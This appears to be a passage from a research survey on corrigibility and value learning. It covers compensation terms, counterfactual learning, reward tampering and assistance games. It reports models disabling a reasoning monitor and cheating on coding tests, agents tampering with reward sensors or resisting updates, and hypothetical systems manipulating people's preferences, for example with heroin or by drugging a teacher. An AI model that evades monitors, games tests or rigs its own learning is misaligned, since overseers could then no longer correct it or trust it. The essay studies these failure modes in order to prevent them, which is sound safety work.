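In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) objects that Holtman's cancelling term has problems if the model includes the agent itself, and proposes a method without such a term. The agent can freely refuse any update. Its reward for an action is the expected value, under its original goal, of taking that action and refusing the update, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its future goals. It loses the bonus if it refuses, and putting effort into preventing an update lowers its reward.

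The new goal's zero point doesn't affect this calculation, because the agent scores everything by the old goal. But the agent also calculates this score as if the update won't happen, so the score alone gives it no reason to prepare for new values. For other agents that the agent might build, Hudson adds a large penalty for any that would resist correction, which requires a list of the actions that create them.

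Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor watched their reasoning and could shut them down. When their only goal was to pass the tests and they were told they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1.0% of the time, although they cheated about as often. This shows that models can follow a description of such a goal, but they weren't trained on it in this experiment.

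### Predictions and permissions

The corrected formula requires the agent to predict how well it will pursue goals it doesn't yet have. Armstrong concedes in his essay that this runs into "Löbian" problems, named after the logician Martin Löb, whose theorem limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. A designer could supply the prediction instead, but if the designer's estimate of $E(w \mid v \to w)$ is too low by 2, the agent expects to gain 2 from the switch and has a reason to seek it.

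Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the compensation term is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would expect neither a gain nor a loss. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expectation of the new function (a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of it), so that the agent has a small stake in keeping the term. This brings back a small part of the zero-point problem. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, adding 100 to one of two functions the agent might switch to makes the agent prefer that function by 1 point.

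The agent's incentives also depend on what it conditions its prediction on. Soares and colleagues consider a payment equal to the utility the agent expects given that nobody presses the button. Suppose the agent's normal utility function assigns 10 to a fair coin landing heads and 0 to tails. If the agent just watches the toss, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the payment after tails is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm can't change how the coin lands. Armstrong's random blocking device avoids this if the agent computes the payment after seeing the coin. After tails, the agent would have got 0 if the signal had been blocked, so the payment is 0 and the arm gains it nothing.

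These calculations don't determine when values should change, or to what. Several commenters on Armstrong's essay worried that the agent would calmly accept a switch from promoting human welfare to making paperclips if a corrupt or careless person pressed the right buttons. Armstrong replied that the agent accepts only changes made through the approved process and resists all others, because it isn't compensated for them. The difficulty is then to define the approved process, since, as Armstrong writes in the essay, an agent with stupid criteria for changing its values will change them in a stupid way.

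The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether compensation was needed. A compensated agent acts as if its values will almost certainly never change, so he argued that any objection to giving an agent that false belief applies equally to compensating it. Armstrong replied that the agent's beliefs stay accurate, but it can't profit from acting on them. Christiano preferred an agent that treats what is valuable as a fact it can learn about but can't change. Another commenter defended compensation as a stopgap for early systems, because programmers can already describe an input field that they control, but don't yet know how to define a fact about value that neither they nor the agent can affect.

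## Can the values be made to depend on something the agent cannot affect?

If a designer could supply the kind of fact Christiano wanted, one the agent can discover but not change, the learning process would be uninfluenceable and the zero points would stop mattering. But such a fact is hard to find and to describe to the agent.

### What the agent would have been told

Armstrong and colleagues explain their version of this idea with an envelope. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. If it follows the instruction properly, it can't affect its own goal. If we instead tell it to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write a goal for itself and put it inside. We could also tell it to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if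 we had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but that note is no evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

The same approach can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy $\pi_0$ and defines

$$\eta_i(\mu) \;=\; \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,p_i(h).$$

This is the credence that the original process would have given hypothesis $i$, on average, if the agent had followed $\pi_0$ in environment $\mu$. The agent takes $\eta_i(\mu)$ as the probability that $R_i$ is right in that environment. It doesn't have to follow the default policy itself, and its observations affect its values only by helping it work out which environment it is in. As in any uninfluenceable process, its expected final credence in $R_i$ is the same under every policy, and here it equals

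$$\sum_\mu P(\mu)\,\eta_i(\mu) \;=\; q_i(\pi_0),$$

the expected final credence that the original process gives under the default policy. A constant $c_i$ therefore adds $c_i\,q_i(\pi_0)$ to the value of every policy, and it cancels.

Suppose the gardening robot's default policy is to leave the flower catalogue in a drawer. Showing the catalogue no longer affects which values the robot learns, because it doesn't change what the owner would have said without it. The robot's credence in the flower hypothesis stays at 0.5, so adding a constant $c$ to the utility function under that hypothesis adds $0.5c$ to the expected utility of both plans.

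The construction also fixes the problem in *Cake, or death!*, where the agent avoided a question because it could predict the answer. If asking is the default policy and the agent knows the programmer would say "cake", it is already certain that the cake function is correct, so it makes a cake without asking.

The default policy can still be a bad one even when the constants cancel. If the designer's default is to show the catalogue, the robot's credence in the flower hypothesis is 0.6 whatever it does, and it plants flowers. With the other default, it plants vegetables. Similarly, if the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the designer determines the child's career by choosing which parent the default policy asks. A default that asks neither parent leaves the credences unchanged.

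### Working out what would have happened

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies this design to a grid that contains rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent visits. The agent can also step on two squares, one that reverses the sign of its reward for rocks and one that does the same for diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learner makes both rewards positive and collects everything. The counterfactual agent has a default policy of going to the user and staying there. Once it knows how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

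Everitt and colleagues analyse such designs with diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. In the counterfactual design, the only paths from a user's actual corrections to the reward go through the agent's later actions. So the agent can gain from influencing the corrections only by making them more informative about what would have happened under the default policy.

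Even this incentive can cause trouble. Suppose the gardening robot starts with credences of one half and its owner can say truthfully which planting is right. The robot scores 3.5 without the answer and 5 with it, so it would sacrifice up to 1.5 points to get the answer, whatever constants we add. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might interrogate its user forcefully to learn more.

The agent must also be able to work out the counterfactual. According to Everitt and colleagues, it can learn to do this if the mechanism that produces the reward function is stable and works the same way in the actual world as it would under the default policy. A user who always corrects the same mistake meets this condition. But if someone has lived with a robot for ten years, there may be little evidence of what they would have wanted without it.

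An agent of this kind may also ignore a real correction that its owner would not have made under the default policy. Suppose the robot damages a hedge, and its owner tells it to take more care of hedges. If the default policy is to stand still, the hedge would have survived and the owner would not have given the instruction, so the robot may ignore it.

*MONA* (2025) uses the same path criterion to analyse a different design, in which each action earns only an immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The agent has an incentive to control its present state and these two rewards, but not later states or rewards. Adding a constant to a reward function the agent might acquire later therefore can't affect its present action, though the agent may still gain by influencing the approval it is about to receive.

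Leaving an arrow out of a diagram gives no protection if the agent can create that connection in practice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the theory of reinforcement learning places the mechanism that provides rewards outside the agent's environment, whereas a generalist agent shares its environment with the computer that stores the rewards. The envelope has the same weakness, because an agent can't change what someone wrote an hour ago but may be able to change the file that its program reads to find out. Armstrong and colleagues therefore add that the agent must properly obey the instruction.

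### Forbidding actions that shift beliefs about value

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) keeps the agent's learning rule and restricts its actions. The agent takes one action, which produces a state of the world, and then observes a reward. If its sensor is working, the reward equals the utility of that state under the true utility function, which the agent doesn't know. The reward is therefore evidence about that function, but the agent's action may also have tampered with the sensor.

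In their example, a chess-playing agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and it has two candidate utility functions.

| Utility function | Agent's credence | Neutral position | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U_1$ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $U_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Without restrictions, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor to always read 1. Only $U_2$ gives a lost game utility 1, so the agent becomes certain of $U_2$ and values its loss at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

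To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter have the agent predict both what reward the sensor will report and what the reward should be, given the agent's credences in the utility functions. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that might result. After a loss with the fixed sensor, the first prediction assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while the second assigns it probability 1/3, so the rule forbids the action.

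Everitt and Hutter prove that, after any permitted action, the agent's expected credence in each utility function equals its initial credence $p_i$. The value of a permitted action $a$ therefore reduces to

$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,\sum_i p_i\,U_i(s).$$

Losing is now worth $-\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Adding a constant $c_i$ to each function adds $\sum_i p_i c_i$ to the value of every permitted action. The constants aren't entirely arbitrary here, because the agent learns the level of utility from the reward. If we add 1 to $U_2$, an honest reward in the neutral position will reveal which function is true.

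A designer could also build an agent that maximises the reduced formula directly. With fixed credences, that agent would never learn, like the sandwich drone. If it used its latest credences at each step, its goal would change over time, and it would have a reason to avoid learning so that its future self kept its present goal. Everitt and Hutter's agent avoids both problems because it still scores its actions by its later credences but can't take actions that would shift them in a predictable direction.

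A small simulation tested the rule with ten candidate utility functions, five situations and four sensor settings. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose the sensor setting that reported the highest reward. The restricted agent chose among the permitted actions, and for most parameter values these all left the sensor accurate.

The rule still permits some tampering. Suppose the chess agent has a credence of one half in each function, and an action reverses the sign of every reward. After a loss, the agent still expects to observe 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the two predictions agree and the rule permits the action. The agent will then learn the wrong function every time. (With credences of 2/3 and 1/3, the predictions disagree, although the paper lists the reversal as permitted.) If the agent could act again after seeing the reward, it would expect to do equally well with or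 without the reversal, so it might reverse its rewards to save a trivial amount of effort. Everitt and Hutter cover only a single action, and leave longer sequences and approximate agreement between the predictions as open problems.

### Assistance games

These designs begin with a rule for learning values and then limit the harm it can do. An *assistance game*, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, begins with a person who already has a reward function, and an AI assistant has to infer that function while helping to maximise it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the example of a coding task, where the hidden part of the reward could be the tests the finished program has to pass.

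The assistant learns about the reward from the human's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that in the standard game both players know the assistant's prior, so the human can predict how each action will change the assistant's beliefs and can choose actions partly to inform the assistant. To interpret an action, the assistant has to consider what the human would have done if they had had different goals.

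If $p_i$ is the prior probability that $R_i$ is the human's reward function, the value of the assistant's policy $\pi$ is

$$V(\pi) \;=\; \sum_i p_i \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, i)\,R_i(h).$$

The probability of a history now depends on $i$, because people with different goals behave differently. Adding $c_i$ to each function adds $\sum_i p_i c_i$ to the value of every policy. We can also write this formula in terms of the assistant's final credences, as in the original account of the learning agent. But Bayes' rule now determines those credences, so their average always equals the prior.

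In the garden example, suppose the owner is equally likely to want vegetables or flowers, and will name the one they want if the robot asks without showing the catalogue. After seeing the catalogue, an owner who wants flowers still says "flowers", but an owner who wants vegetables says "flowers" 60% of the time. The table compares a robot that believes the answer with one that plays the assistance game and knows how the catalogue affects people. Both robots' utilities include an added constant $c$ under the flower hypothesis.

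| | Ask without the catalogue | Show the catalogue, then ask |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the answer: expected final credence in flowers | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Believes the answer: value of the plan | $5 + 0.5c$ | $4.4 + 0.8c$ |
| Assistance game: expected final credence in flowers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Assistance game: value of the plan | $5 + 0.5c$ | $3.8 + 0.5c$ |

The first robot shows the catalogue if $c$ is more than 2. The second never does, because the catalogue only makes the answer less informative. If it did show the catalogue and the answer was "flowers", its credence in the flower hypothesis would be 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, leaving a 0.375 probability that it would be planting the wrong thing.

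*AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. A designer could add a different constant to each goal's utility without changing what an optimal assistant does, but the units of utility would still matter.

### Shah and Armstrong on heroin and strawberries

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah illustrates the first robot's fault with another example. Alice prefers apples to bananas, and a robot infers that she likes whichever fruit she eats. The robot finds apples easier to grasp, so it throws the bananas away, watches her eat an apple and concludes that she likes apples. Alice's preference is unambiguous, and the robot's conclusion happens to be correct. The fault arises because the robot's designers optimise its actions but leave its rule for updating beliefs fixed, so it learns to exploit the rule. In an assistance game, the robot maximises expected reward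 under its prior, and its inferences have to take its own actions into account.

Armstrong thought this moved the problem elsewhere. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, he argued that a prior over preferences is of little use without a rule that links behaviour to preferences. If someone keeps going back to a restaurant for the same dish, they probably like it. But the visits are much weaker evidence of that if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant. Assistance games commonly assume that people know their own reward function and pursue it rationally, perhaps with random mistakes. An AI system that made this assumption could give someone heroin, hear them ask for more, and conclude that it had found an efficient way to satisfy them.

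Shah distinguished between learning the wrong thing and rigging the learning process. An AI system with a false model of people might give someone heroin as an experiment and wrongly conclude that the person loves it. But it wouldn't give heroin to make the person ask for it, because within the game the person's reward function is fixed from the start. Similarly, if the garden robot wrongly believes that the catalogue has no effect on the answer, it may plant flowers for an owner who wants vegetables. It still has no reason to show the catalogue, since it expects the same credences either way.

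Armstrong's reply concerned an AI system that can predict people well. Suppose it predicts that a person will refuse heroin if asked first, but will want more if injected first. If it also assumes that the person is rational, it has to find one reward function that explains both answers. Armstrong argues in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that a compound function can do this, by rewarding going without heroin if the system asks first and having heroin if the system injects the person first. The system's reasoning is sound, given its assumption, but the best policy under that function may still be to inject the person. Armstrong adds that Bayesian reasoning makes the problem worse. A cruder system could disregard anything a person says under the influence of a forced injection, but a Bayesian one must explain even an answer it has only predicted.

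The zero point still matters within the compound function. Suppose that, in each of the two situations, the function gives 1 to the outcome the person then prefers and 0 to the other. Asking first and injecting first are equally good, since each can lead to a reward of 1. If we add 3 to both outcomes after an injection, the function still fits both answers, but the system now prefers to inject. A constant added to the whole hypothesis would cancel, but this one affects the system's choice because it applies to only one branch. The person's answers within each branch can't determine its value.

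People can give evidence that compares the branches. Someone who says "don't inject me" is comparing a life with the injection to a life without it. Armstrong accepts that this makes an assistance game somewhat safer than learning from observation alone. He expects the advantage to disappear with very capable systems. They would recognise that people can be pushed into endorsing things they would rather avoid, and could exploit cases that nobody had thought to mention.

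He also describes a person who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most of us wouldn't mind if an AI system gently persuaded this person to try some, but we would mind if it did the same with heroin, or if it prevented people from ever acquiring new tastes. With both strawberries and heroin, the person first refuses and later approves, and a very persuasive system may barely distinguish arguing from forcing. Armstrong concludes that the rule linking behaviour to preferences has to include our judgements about which changes are acceptable.

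Shah agreed with much of this. He claimed only that an optimal policy for an assistance game doesn't rig learning relative to that game's prior. He accepted that it is probably unsafe to assume people are rational, and that assistance games don't come close to dealing with people who acquire new preferences. Shah's claim is enough to deal with the zero point as long as each hypothesis is a complete reward function. Armstrong's objection shows that a designer who builds such functions out of separate parts still has to choose the levels of those parts.

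### Corrections after the start

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while the agent is running, because the agent can then influence whether and how they do so. An uninfluenceable process therefore requires designers to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They suggest seeking compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to modify. Such a compromise could work if the constants have known limits, since weaker influence needs a larger constant to change the choice.

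Everitt and colleagues propose a different compromise, in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as though nobody will ever replace its learning process. It then has no reason to prevent or cause a replacement, so its users can still step in if the process goes wrong. This resembles the indifference that compensation produces and has a similar drawback, because the agent also has no reason to keep the replacement mechanism working.

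### An agent that wants smiles

In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Holtman, who simulated the petrol car factory, described an agent that would drug its teacher to get smiles even though its learning process is uninfluenceable. Holtman therefore objects that uninfluenceability does not have the effect its name suggests.

Holtman concludes that the definition needs further constraints and suggests modelling the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment. Holtman would also look for ways to constrain the actual environment before looking for constraints on the agent's beliefs about it.

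By Shah's standard this isn't rigging, since the agent has simply received a bad reward function. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help the teacher. In an assistance game where the assistant treats smiles only as evidence of what the teacher wants, not as its goal, a smile caused by a drug gives it no information, so it has no reason to use the drug. This protection depends on the assistant knowing that the drug causes smiles whatever the teacher wants.

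### People who really do change

Assistance games usually give the human one reward function for the whole game. Carroll and colleagues describe a case where the reward function changes. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget what she said and order fast food. If the assistant always follows her first reward function, she has no way to change her mind. If it follows her last one, it can gain by calming her worries about her health until she is content with fast food.

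If the default policy is inaction, the counterfactual construction gives the natural-shifts objective, which serves the preferences Alice would have had if the assistant had done nothing. But suppose Alice would have given up her diet within a month without help, but has come to enjoy vegetables with the assistant's encouragement. Under this objective, the assistant should order the fast food she would have wanted, even though she no longer wants it.

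Carroll and colleagues also find that telling a different story about the same mathematical model can change whether the influence seems acceptable. The formal structure alone may therefore not determine which preferences should count. For example, we could model the strawberries and the heroin with the same states, actions and numbers.

One response is to treat an apparent change of preference as learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who has a fixed reward function but is still learning how to act on it, while an observer tries to infer the function from the person's early mistakes and later improvement. This fits the strawberry example if we assume that the person would always have enjoyed strawberries. But the model doesn't show when that assumption is right, and someone could say that the heroin user learned something too.

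*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows the human to have a different preference in each of many rounds played with the assistant. The assistant sees only what the human does and the reward that follows. The paper gives efficient learning methods for both players that earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as play continues.

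A percentage guarantee depends on the zero point, even though which policies are optimal here doesn't. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 0.5 and the best pair of policies earns 0.5 per round. The guarantee is then about 0.32 per round. If we add 0.5 to every reward, the best pair earns 1 and the guarantee rises to 0.63, which is only 0.13 on the original scale.

The guarantee also requires that the whole sequence of preferences be fixed before the first round. Alice's preferences may change every day, but not in response to what the assistant has done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist someone whose preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as a viewer's tastes do when a video service shapes them.
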